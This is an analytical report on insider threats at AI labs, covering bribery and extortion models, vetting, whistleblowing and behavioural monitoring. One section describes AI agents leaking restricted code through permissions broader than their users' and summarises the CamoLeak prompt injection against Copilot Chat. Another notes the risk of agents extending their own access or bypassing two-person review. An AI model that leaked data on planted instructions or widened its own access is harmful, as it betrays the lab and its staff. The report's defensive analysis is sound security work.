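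ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights. Staff may discuss them only in approved rooms, may face travel bans, and may have to live on or next to the site. Only people cleared by a single country's government, such as cleared Americans, would have access, which would exclude many of the researchers labs now hire from abroad. The rules apply even when a critical system is down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ban on working in two top compartments as especially hard for AI, where progress often comes from combining ideas across areas.

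RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet secure weights to SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Weights in production would also need new hardware, because a service open to the public can't run on an isolated network.

Experts in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as soundproofed rooms, while those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential against states. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts generally accepted that strong security was both necessary and expensive, whichever point they stressed, but disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified the disruption. RAND's levels are based on expert judgement, not measured rates of theft, so the evidence can't settle that question.

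Some of the most useful controls, such as tight limits on transferring weights out of storage, short administrator sessions and a ban on USB drives, would hardly slow researchers who don't need the weight files. Security and research conflict mainly over protecting insights.

### Reaching restricted information through an AI agent

Every control described so far depends on the lab knowing who is asking for what. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, make that harder to know. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models, like the employees who use them, often have access to training systems, security controls and private code. Models that automate research will need even more access, because they have to read the codebase and run experiments.

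An AI agent can weaken access controls when its account has broader rights than the person using it. An employee who can't open another team's repository can ask the agent how that team solved a problem. The agent, which has access, opens the repository and summarises the answer. The file system checks only the agent's permission, not the employee's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such an assistant as "an intermediary with broader permissions than any individual user". In the example with ten compartments, one recruited researcher whose agent can read all ten can again reach everything.

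Nobody has publicly documented an insider stealing a lab's techniques this way, but researchers have shown related failures in real products. In 2025 they demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack in which planted instructions made GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, leak code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. An employee with a legitimate account could simply ask the assistant for information, without having to trick it as an outside attacker did in CamoLeak.

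A lab can fix part of this by giving each agent only the access rights of the person it is working for, and by logging that person's name with every file the agent opens. Without the name, the log would record only that an agent read some code, which happens thousands of times a day, and unusual reading by one employee would be very hard to spot.

File permission checks don't help if the lab has trained the assistant on its own restricted code, because the assistant may then reproduce it in a suggestion without opening any file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a review before any lab trains a model on sensitive insights, and want the resulting model kept inside the same security boundary as the material. At ISL4 they would also ban assistants that send data to outside companies, which is a serious restriction for most firms but less so for an AI lab, whose own assistants run in-house.

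Agents can also undermine the two-person rule. If a lab lets an agent review and approve code, an insider who is good at steering the agent may no longer need a second person. Delaney and colleagues want labs to report how much model-written code enters production without human review, and whether models can extend their own access. They also ask whether internal models refuse plainly harmful requests from authorised staff. Refusals might stop a clumsy insider, but researchers routinely ask models to explain a colleague's training method, so a model is unlikely to refuse that request.

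Giving each compartment its own assistant, trained only on that compartment's material, would restore most of the protection. But these assistants would be less useful because they couldn't find connections between teams' work, which is one of the things labs most want agents to do.

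## When a bribe or threat succeeds: price, refusal and collusion

Even under strict access controls, some employees at an AI lab can reach something worth stealing. Whether one of them steals it for a recruiter depends on what the recruiter offers or threatens, what the employee stands to lose, and whether anyone reports the approach. Economists have modelled each of these factors for ordinary crime and corruption, and the simple model below borrows from their work. Its dollar amounts and probabilities are invented for illustration, and only the comparisons between them matter.

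### The employee's decision

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. On this view, an employee accepts a recruiter's proposal if

B + C > pL + m

where B is the bribe, C is the harm the recruiter threatens for refusing, p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss if caught, and m is the moral cost, meaning the smallest payment that would overcome the employee's scruples if there were no risk at all. Without a threat, C is zero, and the lowest bribe that works is pL + m.

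| Employee | p | L | m | Lowest bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support contractor | 10% | $40,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Engineer with shares | 10% | $3 million | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| The same engineer, confident of escaping notice | 1% | $3 million | $200,000 | $230,000 |

The engineer costs far more to bribe than the contractor, mainly because the engineer has more to lose. Becker points out that the same prison sentence costs high earners more, since they give up more income while inside. A dismissed employee may also forfeit shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. Shares already sold add much less to the loss, so a lab may lose some of this protection when its staff can suddenly sell. Rich people also value extra money less. A bribe of $100,000 doubles the savings of someone who has $100,000, but adds only 2% to those of someone who has $5 million.

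High pay protects a lab only if employees think they might get caught, because L is multiplied by p. In the table, an engineer who puts the risk at 1% instead of 10% costs less than half as much to bribe. Raising p from 10% to 20% would raise the engineer's price to $800,000, as would doubling the loss to $6 million. Better detection is probably much cheaper for a lab than giving every engineer another $3 million in shares.

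Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in US states, which found that the chance of punishment usually affected the number of offences more than its severity did. He takes this to mean that offenders like risk. Engineers tempted by a bribe may be more cautious than those offenders, in which case severity would matter more to them. Harsh penalties can also backfire, because judges and juries may be less willing to convict, which lowers the chance of punishment.

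The moral cost is the hardest term to measure, and it can be negative. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and RAND reports that Cuba recruited her through her opposition to US policy in Central America. Someone who thinks the act is right may do it for nothing, and a high salary deters them only because they could lose it. Recruiters can also lower the moral cost by lying. RAND gives the example of paying someone to "try out this great new demo product". An employee who believes this sees no moral problem or risk, so a very small payment may be enough.

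### How a threat changes the sum

A threat works through C, which a lab can't reduce by raising pay. Few parents would put a price on a child's life, so a threat against a child can outweigh everything on the other side of the inequality even if the parent only half believes it. When Colombian court employees went on a nationwide strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of higher pay, according to *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006). The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice that drug cartels gave officials.

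In their model, a pressure group can bribe an official, threaten punishment, or do both. The group pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and spends resources on the punishment only if the official refuses. Because a small bribe or threat takes almost no resources, the group always uses both, and together they exactly equal what the official loses by going along. A group that can make threats therefore pays smaller bribes. If the engineer in the table took a threat as seriously as a loss of $400,000, a $100,000 bribe would be enough. A small payment in a court record therefore doesn't prove that the insider would have accepted that amount alone, because there may also have been a threat that nobody mentioned.

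An official who gives in to such a group ends up no better off than one who refuses and takes the punishment, because the group pays only as much as it must. Coerced employees would therefore gain a lot if someone removed the threat. Dal Bó and colleagues also find that threats drive able people away from public office, and that raising wages enough to bring them back may cost more than reducing the threats. A lab could similarly struggle to fill jobs with access to model weights if its staff came to see those jobs as dangerous.

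High pay makes the first favour more expensive to buy, but it can also give a blackmailer a stronger hold afterwards. Suppose the engineer has already done one small favour, and exposure would cost them $2 million in salary and shares. The recruiter threatens to report the favour unless the engineer copies something more valuable. C is now $2 million, while copying brings the moral cost, m, and a 10% risk of losing $3 million, so the engineer will refuse only if m is above $1.7 million. A contractor who would lose $30,000 by exposure, and who faces a 10% risk of losing $40,000, will refuse if m is above $26,000. In the model, an amnesty works by lowering C.

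Tougher enforcement against bribery may also push recruiters towards threats. *Bribes and bullets* (Lessing, 2017) argues that crackdowns on drug cartels raise the price of bribes, and that cartels use violence to lower it where corruption is widespread and violence adds little to the punishment they already face. Brazilian cartels turned to nonviolent strategies after the state began to punish violence more heavily than nonviolent trafficking. Mexico's war on all cartels "without distinctions" encouraged attacks on the state. For AI labs, this is a reason to punish threats against employees much more severely than bribes. Such penalties would do little to restrain a foreign intelligence officer who faces no punishment for either, and cartels that fight the police are only loosely comparable to people trying to steal a file quietly.

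### The recruiter's risk

Recruiters also risk being reported each time they approach someone. Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time, and each accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. One report ends the operation. People who ignore the approach change nothing, so the chance that an acceptance comes before a report is a/(a + r). The same odds apply after each acceptance, so the chance of getting k acceptances before any report is (a/(a + r))^k.

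| Chance that a target accepts | Chance that a target reports | One insider | Two insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 5% | 28.6% | 8.2% |

Raising the reporting rate from 5% to 20% cuts the recruiter's chance of getting one insider to about a third of what it was, and the chance of getting two to about a tenth. Only the ratio of a to r matters, so doubling the number who report helps as much as halving the number who accept. Doubling reports is probably easier, because 93% of targets in the lower row neither accept nor report, and a lab only has to persuade some of those honest people to forward a message.

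The formula assumes that approaches are independent, but they often aren't. The briber in the AT&T case paid early recruits to suggest colleagues, and people know which of their friends need money. If an introduction raised the second person's chance of accepting to 10%, with the chance of reporting still at 5%, the chance of getting two insiders would rise from 8.2% to 19%. Warnings lower the briber's chances, since a company that tells its staff about one approach will probably hear about the next one sooner.

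It also assumes that a report ends the operation. Lapsus$ advertised for insiders in public, so reporting the advert achieved little. The success of a mass advert depends on how many people see it. If one person in 1,000 would accept, an advert that reaches 1,000 suitable employees has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and an advert that reaches 3,000 has a 95% chance. A lab can't stop that by encouraging reports, so it has to limit what any one employee can take.

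Most recruiters fall somewhere between these extremes. RAND notes that they can hide who they are, which makes reports less dangerous to them. A recruiter whose fake profile gets reported may make another. If only one report in four stops the operation, a 20% reporting rate has the same effect as a 5% rate, and the recruiter is back to a 28.6% chance. Reports therefore do little good if the security team doesn't act on them.

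Defenders also benefit because someone who seems to accept may already be working with the police, as the GE Aviation engineer and the Tesla employee were, so recruiters can't trust their own count of successes. Threats can also help defenders because they are harder to ignore than offers. If nobody can ignore an approach, a and r add up to 100%, and the outcome depends on whether a frightened employee gives in or asks for help.

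The formula describes slow cultivation poorly. A paid lecture or a friendly message gives the target nothing obvious to report, and the recruiter has a good idea of whether the target will agree before asking for anything secret.

### Buying the second person

The two-person rule makes recruitment more expensive as well as more difficult. Suppose two engineers like the one in the table must cooperate, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will confess. Each faces a 28% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) instead of 10%, so each wants $1.04 million. The total is $2.08 million, about four times what one engineer working alone would want. If the lab offered lenient treatment to whoever confessed first, and each engineer then put the chance of the other confessing at 50%, the total would reach $3.7 million.

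That sum assumes the recruiter has to pay the second person. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains why an approver may help for much less. In its model, a boss hires a supervisor to report on a worker, such as an engineer who checks a sample of the worker's output for faults. If the boss pays the supervisor a fixed wage, the supervisor has no reason to lie, and the arrangement works. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. When the boss has no other evidence of quality, the supervisor's reports become worthless.

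These secret rewards are seldom cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole's examples are favours and goodwill. Foremen in French workplaces covered for their workers in return for a quieter shop floor, and colonels cover for their regiments in the same way. The equivalent at a lab is approving a colleague's requests as a courtesy. A recruiter who bribes one engineer then gets the second signature without paying for it, from an approver who may never know that anything was wrong, and the price falls from $2.08 million back to about $500,000.

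Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish supervisors who lie about what they found from supervisors who take a reward to stop looking. A lab will have more trouble proving the guilt of an approver who never looks, whether lazy or bribed, than of one who lies, because every approval in the log could be an honest mistake.

Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, which is why organisations move managers around, hire outside consultants and keep journal reviewers anonymous. A lab could assign each request at random to one of 20 approvers in other teams. If a recruiter had bribed one of them, any given request would have only a 5% chance of reaching that person, and an honest approver might question it. The lab could also have a separate team recheck a sample of approvals, which would give it evidence that doesn't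 come from the approver. Approvers from other teams are less likely to take a favour, but they also know less about the work and could more easily miss a theft disguised in unfamiliar code.

*A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) argues that the article Tirole published from this work in 1986 contains an error. His points about favours and long relationships rest largely on examples from workplaces, armies and universities, so they are safer to use than the formal results.

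### RAND's scores for bribery and extortion

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND scored how feasible each route to theft is for each of its five classes of attacker. Its scores for four routes that work on people are:

| Attacker class and budget | Bribery | Extortion | Placing a candidate | Tricking people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OC2, up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
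| OC3, up to $1 million | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| OC4, up to $10 million | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| OC5, up to $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each RAND score is the estimated likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. An operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it doesn't deliver them. The scores also account for whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class, which matters for OC3 because that class includes both crime syndicates and insiders.

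The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed more about the weaker classes of attacker than about states. A lab with stronger security than SL1 should be a harder target than the scores suggest, but a lab that attracts many attempts faces a higher total risk. If ten independent groups each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%.

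The jump from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3 fits the illustrative prices above, since a $10,000 budget can't buy the $500,000 engineer but a $1 million budget can. Two engineers at $2.08 million are beyond an OC3 budget but well within an OC4 one, so a two-person rule that really required two bribes would mainly help against criminals.

The scores are harder to reconcile with high reporting rates. For an operation to have a 60–80% chance of recruiting one insider before a report ends it, targets must accept 1.5 to 4 times as often as they make an effective report. A score of 4 therefore implies that RAND's experts expected syndicates to choose their targets well, hide who they were, or face very few effective reports. A score of 1 implies at least four effective reports for each acceptance, or too little money to get any acceptances.

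### Whether cheap telecom bribes contradict the scores

Criminals offered T-Mobile staff $300 for each SIM swap and bought a login at C&M Software for about $2,700. An OC2 attacker's budget would cover either sum, yet RAND estimates that such an attacker has no more than a 20% chance of successful bribery.

RAND's scores and the known cases mostly don't conflict. RAND scored steps towards stealing model weights, which few people at a lab can read, while thousands of phone-shop workers can transfer a customer's phone number. Each score is for one operation, but the known cases are the successes among an unknown number of attempts, and even a 20% chance would produce many successes over enough attempts. The bribe is also only part of the cost. The group behind the C&M theft worked on it for months and needed people who could move and launder the money. Criminals who paid insiders over a long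 period, as at AT&T, spent far more than $10,000.

The C&M case still counts against a score of 1 for OC2. The average technology company in RAND's definition also has contractors on ordinary wages with useful logins, like the $6,000 contractor in the first table. An opportunist who found one could afford the bribe, and RAND would count a login that brought the thief closer to the weights as a success. RAND's view that even a petty criminal can threaten someone is compatible with its score of 1 for extortion only if making the threat is easy and getting something useful from it without an arrest is hard.

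The difference between a 1 and a 2 matters because RAND used the scores to decide which security level each defence belongs to. As a rule, it placed measures against a type of attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the levels after talking to experts. Bribery and extortion score 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against recruited insiders start at SL3. If RAND's experts had put an OC2 attacker's chance of bribing someone at 25% instead of 20% or less, the same rule would have pointed to SL2, and many more companies would have to adopt those defences.

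## Vetting, supporting and monitoring employees

RAND's recommended defences against recruited insiders start at SL3, and many of them apply to people rather than files. A lab can check employees before and after hiring them, offer them help when a recruiter or creditor pressures them, and monitor what they do on its systems. These measures matter most for algorithmic insights, which access controls protect poorly.

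### Commercial checks and government clearances

An American company usually pays a screening firm to confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and previous jobs, and to search court records for convictions. Federal law requires the employer to get the applicant's written consent, and to show them the report before rejecting them because of it. The check can expose a false CV or a crude false identity, but it reveals little about what someone seeking to steal secrets could use against the applicant.

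A government clearance starts with a long form about the applicant's homes, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign relatives and travel. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, and some agencies add a polygraph test.

| Subject | Typical commercial check | US Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Court and database searches | Police, court and FBI records |
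| Finances | Often nothing; sometimes a credit report | Debts, bankruptcies, unpaid taxes, property abroad |
| Foreign contacts | Nothing | Relatives, close contacts, travel, dealings with foreign officials |
| Interviews | Sometimes a referee | The applicant, colleagues, neighbours |
| After hiring | Rarely repeated | Automated checks of criminal and financial records, and a duty to report changes |

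Repeating background checks after hiring probably matters most, but most private employers never do it. The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, which left plenty of time for someone to run up debts or meet a recruiter. It has been replacing those reviews with continuous checks.

US labs can use only some of the government's vetting methods. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, so a lab there could probably check the credit reports of staff who handle model weights. A government agency has to sponsor each security clearance, usually for work on a government contract, and normally only US citizens qualify.

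### Spies who passed

The best long-run evidence on people with security clearances who turned to espionage comes from the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. The centre opened in 1986, the year after the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, including John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, using mostly public sources.

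| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Volunteers | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruits of a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruits of family or friends | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Money as main or only motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties as main or only motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Coercion as main or only motive | 5 | 0 | 0 |

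Of the 209, 138 (about two-thirds) held a clearance when they began spying, so the government had already vetted and approved them. This is the closest these figures come to a count of people who turned after they were hired. It fits the view of Charney (2014) in *The Psychology of Espionage* that people more often become spies because of later circumstances than join already intending to spy.

Clearances may still be useful. People with clearances have the secrets worth selling, and the figures can't include anyone the process rejected or put off. About four million Americans hold clearances, and the study found 37 cleared people who began spying in the 26 years from 1990. Even if investigators missed nine out of ten spies, the total would be roughly one holder in 10,000.

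Clearance procedures have missed several spies. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba with his wife for about 30 years and gained a Top Secret clearance during that time. The couple admired Fidel Castro, had money and took no payment, so a check on their finances would have found nothing odd. Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had practised taking polygraph tests while in Cuba in 1985. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was already writing papers for money for a contact in China when he went back to the Pentagon in 2001 and regained his Top Secret clearance. A jury convicted him in 2009.

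Screening has caught some people working for foreign intelligence services. Chinese officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, about $70,000 and encouraged him to apply for government jobs. The CIA's hiring process exposed him before he got one. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. Sixteen months later he did badly in a routine polygraph test, which prompted the investigation that led to his arrest in 1996.

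Financial checks would have given a warning in only a minority of cases. Herbig found reports that 68 of the 209 (33%) had trouble with debt before the spying began and that 44 (21%) showed unexplained affluence during it. Public sources surely miss some debts. But 68% of those in the latest group whose payments are known received nothing, so their employers had no new money to notice.

The study also suggests that most spies volunteer. Of the 207 people whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered, foreign services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer's older summary of similar data, put the share of spies with security clearances who volunteered, or were brought in by a friend who had, at about 75%.

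These proportions probably understate recruitment. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which covers 148 cases up to 1998, reports that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers before they passed anything on, but only 7% of recruits. Volunteers often walk into an embassy that the FBI is watching, while recruits have a professional handler who advises them on how to avoid getting caught. Recruits who were never caught are missing from both studies.

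Coercion looks rare in Herbig's figures, but Fischer lists it as a motive for six of about 30 people whom foreign services sought out and recruited. These cases are few, date from the Cold War, and mostly involve people in government jobs, so they are a rough guide at best to what an AI researcher might face. They are still a reason not to design vetting around greed alone.

### Family abroad and the limits on suspicion

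Clearance investigators pay a lot of attention to foreign relatives, and some evidence supports this. In Fischer's data, 39% of the spies had foreign relatives, a higher share than among cleared staff in general. Among spies recruited by a foreign service, the share was 70%. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives came from friendly countries.

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, half of them with close family abroad, and two of the 5,000 are recruited insiders. If the 70% figure applied, an average of 1.4 insiders would have close family abroad, or about one in 1,800 people in that group, compared with 0.6, or about one in 4,200, among the rest. Having close family abroad would roughly double a tiny risk. A lab that excluded everyone with close family abroad would lose half its staff and still have a fair chance of employing a recruited insider.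 Secrecy News, summarising the 2008 edition of the Pentagon centre's study, reports that 65% of American spies were native born.

Such a rule would exclude many of the top AI researchers in the United States. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top-tier researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A lab that hired only those with American first degrees would exclude nearly two-thirds of these researchers.

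Excluding foreign nationals would also probably break the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American employers from discriminating by national origin, with an exception for jobs that legally require a clearance. Immigration law bars them from rejecting refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export controls can restrict what a foreign employee sees, but they don't give companies a general right to hire only citizens. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had refused to consider refugees and people with asylum, and dropped the case in 2025. An American lab would therefore probably need the government's backing to adopt the cleared-staff rule at ISL5.

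The China Initiative shows what can go wrong when an institution focuses its suspicion on one country. The Justice Department began it in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft committed for China. Some of its cases were strong, including the prosecution of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who cultivated the GE Aviation engineer. But only 19 of the 77 cases that *MIT Technology Review* examined included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant forms.

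Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury had failed to agree. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions, but that grouping cases by country had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

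The damage went well beyond the defendants. In the survey of Chinese-American scientists published in 2023, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them. The survey took place during the pandemic, when hostility towards Asian Americans was rising, so the initiative can't account for all of these responses.

Fear among staff is a security problem as well as an injustice, because frightened employees are less likely to report attempts to bribe or coerce them. A lab can reduce this fear by asking everyone with the same access the same questions about their conduct, including paid outside work, roles in other companies, gifts, and contact with foreign officials or anyone who wants internal information.

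### Helping employees before a recruiter does

Heuer lists four conditions that usually precede this kind of betrayal: an opportunity, a motive, weakened inhibitions, and an event that triggers the decision. Vetting is mainly meant to find motives that already exist. Support can remove a motive that appears later, or reduce the impact of an event that would otherwise trigger the decision.

Herbig's data on triggers are incomplete, but an immediate financial crisis and a conflict at work or at home each appear in 16 of the 209 cases. A divorce lawyer's bill can push someone into selling secrets, and a loan from a hardship fund could cover it. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst with a gambling habit, took trips to Las Vegas paid for by a friend who was working for China, and later gave that friend secret documents. Confidential treatment for gambling might have helped him more than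 a loan.

Financial help doesn't remove every money-related motive, because some people also value money as a sign of success. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow to pay off debts, and later said that the money had shown he was "not a failure". Grievance can also be a motive. Heuer argues that people who feel betrayed by their employer find it easier to betray the employer. A 2006 comparison of spies and computer saboteurs, which Herbig describes, found that stressful events, including punishment by the employer, often contributed to their actions. Harsh discipline for small security mistakes could therefore create some of the risk it is meant to reduce.

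How a lab treats people who leave also matters. Ten of the spies Herbig studied used what they remembered of classified material after losing access to it. One of them, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote up secrets from memory for FBI agents posing as Russians. A researcher whom a lab lays off without warning also takes what they remember to their next job.

There is better evidence on reporting than on help with debt. Taiwan credits reports from soldiers with exposing most of the Chinese agents it catches. Tips account for about 28% of the known methods of detection in Herbig's cases, although some will have come from informants abroad rather than colleagues. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members about workplace fraud, found in 2024 that tips uncovered 43% of cases. About half of those tips came from employees. In its earlier surveys, tips uncovered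 nearly half of the frauds at organisations with a hotline and about a third at those without. This suggests that hotlines help, but organisations that set one up may also be better run in other ways.

The Pentagon centre's earlier research found that staff were willing to report colleagues for conduct with an obvious link to security, but not for drinking or debts. A lab should therefore probably ask employees to report approaches made to them and clear breaches by others, and leave personal troubles to a confidential counselling service that doesn't share names with the security team.

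Protection from retaliation has to cover more than dismissal. An employee who reports a suspicious friend and then loses their place on the best project has suffered for reporting, and their colleagues will notice. The lab could promise that anyone it moves for safety keeps their pay, grade and a job of similar standing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put protected channels for whistleblowers at ISL2, a much lower level than they give most personnel measures. These channels also help against recruiters, because someone who can safely report a serious worry about safety has less reason to hand documents to a stranger posing as a campaigner.

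A lab could check whether these measures work by sending staff fake approaches from invented headhunters and counting how many they report, much as companies already test staff with fake phishing emails. Some employees would resent these tests, which would work badly if managers punished people for not reporting an approach.

### How behavioural monitoring works

Behavioural monitoring software compares what employees do with what they normally do. It collects records of logins, files opened, downloads, printing and badge swipes, and over some weeks works out a normal pattern for each person and for others in the same role. It scores departures from those patterns, such as an engineer who usually opens 40 documents a day opening 900 on a Sunday, and sends the highest scores to an analyst.

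Software that flags unusual activity should work against someone like the Twitter engineer who allegedly looked at thousands of accounts that his job gave him no reason to open. It works less well against a thief who takes only what their job requires them to read, or who starts early enough for the theft to become part of their normal pattern. Linwei Ding's copies of Google's designs may have looked like more of his usual notes. The software also can't detect secrets shared in conversation.

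Some systems also try to measure mood. Herbig describes a 2013 study in which Shaw and colleagues developed scales to score archived emails for negative feeling and insider risk. Anger is much more common in offices than betrayal, so a score like this will mostly flag people who dislike their manager. At an AI lab it could also flag employees who are arguing about safety, some of whom may have good reason to collect documents.

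### The base-rate problem

Suppose a lab with 5,000 staff has two recruited insiders. Its software flags 90% of recruited insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two insiders and about 50 of the other 4,998 people. Each flagged person therefore has about a 3.5% chance, or one in 29, of being a recruited insider.

Even if software wrongly flags only 1% of innocent staff, most of the people it flags will be innocent, because there are about 2,500 innocent employees for every guilty one.

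| Approach | Innocent people flagged | Insiders flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 50 | 1.8 of 2 | 3.5% |
| Stricter threshold: 50% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 5 | 1 of 2 | 17% |
| First approach, plus a review that clears 90% of innocent people and keeps 90% of insiders | 5 | 1.6 of 2 | 24% |
| Only the 50 people who can read the weights, one of them recruited | 0.5 | 0.9 of 1 | 65% |

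The last row is the most useful because it shows that monitoring gives much stronger evidence when a lab applies it to a small group with dangerous access, which contains far fewer innocent people. Shortening the access list therefore improves monitoring and reduces the number of possible thieves, but it doesn't help protect insights that hundreds of people know.

The rates are also generous. Nobody has published a measured detection rate for recruited insiders at an AI lab, and two insiders are too few to measure one from. The analysts' workload also depends on the period the 1% covers. At 1% of staff a year, they would have one case a week. At 1% a day, they would have 50 false alarms every working day and would soon stop reading them.

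A flag should therefore only start a private review of records. A small team outside the employee's management can check whether a project deadline or a change of job explains the activity, which will clear most people without their knowing. The team should then delete the flag. If flags stayed on file and the software wrongly flagged a random 1% of honest staff each year, nearly 5% of them would have a flag on file after five years.

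If the review finds something suspicious, searching the logs before interviewing the employee avoids Google's mistake with Ding. Quietly suspending the employee's ability to copy sensitive files limits the damage if they flee, as Twitter's engineer did. If they turn out to be innocent, a temporary suspension is easier to reverse than a dismissal.

Nationality and family background don't belong in the score. Suppose half the staff have relatives abroad and the software treats that as a risk factor, so they draw twice as many false alarms as the other half. About 33 of the 50 innocent people flagged would have relatives abroad. The security team would spend most of its time investigating this group and would therefore find most of its breaches there, which would seem to confirm the rule.

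The law limits monitoring as well. American employers can generally monitor work accounts if they tell staff, and New York requires written notice. European rules are stricter. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages without proper warning. In Germany, a company with a works council needs its agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. A lab with offices in several countries may have to run different monitoring systems in each, and a recruiter could target the office with the weakest one.

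### RAND's personnel measures and what they cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add these measures at each level for protecting insights.

| Level | New personnel measures |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Security training, protection for whistleblowers, structured exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, behavioural monitoring, spot checks on security rules |
| ISL4 | Relationship reporting, strict rules on foreign travel, closer surveillance for insider risk, compulsory holidays and job rotation, review of publications and social media |
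| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check, travel restrictions, no remote work on protected insights, housing on site |

AI labs can make holidays compulsory for the same reason banks do. Someone who has to be at work every day to hide a scheme risks being caught when a colleague takes over for two weeks. The measure is particularly useful for security administrators, who control the alarms that would otherwise catch them.

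Relationship reporting rules require staff to tell their employer about certain personal contacts, but depend on the honesty of the people with the most to hide. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair in 2011 with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report the relationship, but he changed her name on the form to a masculine version.

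The rule can still be useful. It tells honest employees clearly what to do when a friendship might feel awkward to mention, and it lets an employer act on a concealed contact without proving espionage. But a private company that asks staff about their sexual relationships will face limits under privacy law, including California's constitutional right to privacy, which binds private employers. A narrower rule might cover only contacts who ask about work, offer money or represent a foreign government, but it would have missed an intelligence officer who did none of these at first.

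The experts whom RAND consulted agreed that labs should invest in personnel security, monitoring and exit procedures, but they did not agree that the most disruptive measures were worthwhile. Researchers can usually find another employer, so a lab that required them to report relationships and get approval for travel would probably lose some of its best people if its competitors did not do the same. Those who stayed might be more loyal, or they might have stayed because they had fewer job offers.

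The Nvidia affair has made this argument more heated. Revell (2026), in *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns*, reports the case for alarm. But Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warns that the American response could cost the United States more than the alleged operation cost China. Castro's article is mainly about export controls, but the same worry applies to measures aimed at staff. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) calls for evidence-based responses. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, sets out the general test that the benefits of measures against spying should exceed their costs.

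Supporters of tighter rules can reply that the burden falls mostly on a few people if a lab bases the rules on each employee's access. In a lab of 5,000, the 50 engineers who can read the weights might accept financial checks and travel approval in return for higher pay, as people do in jobs that require a security clearance, and the other 4,950 employees would not be affected. This works for weights, but many more employees know the lab's research insights, so the critics' objection is stronger there.

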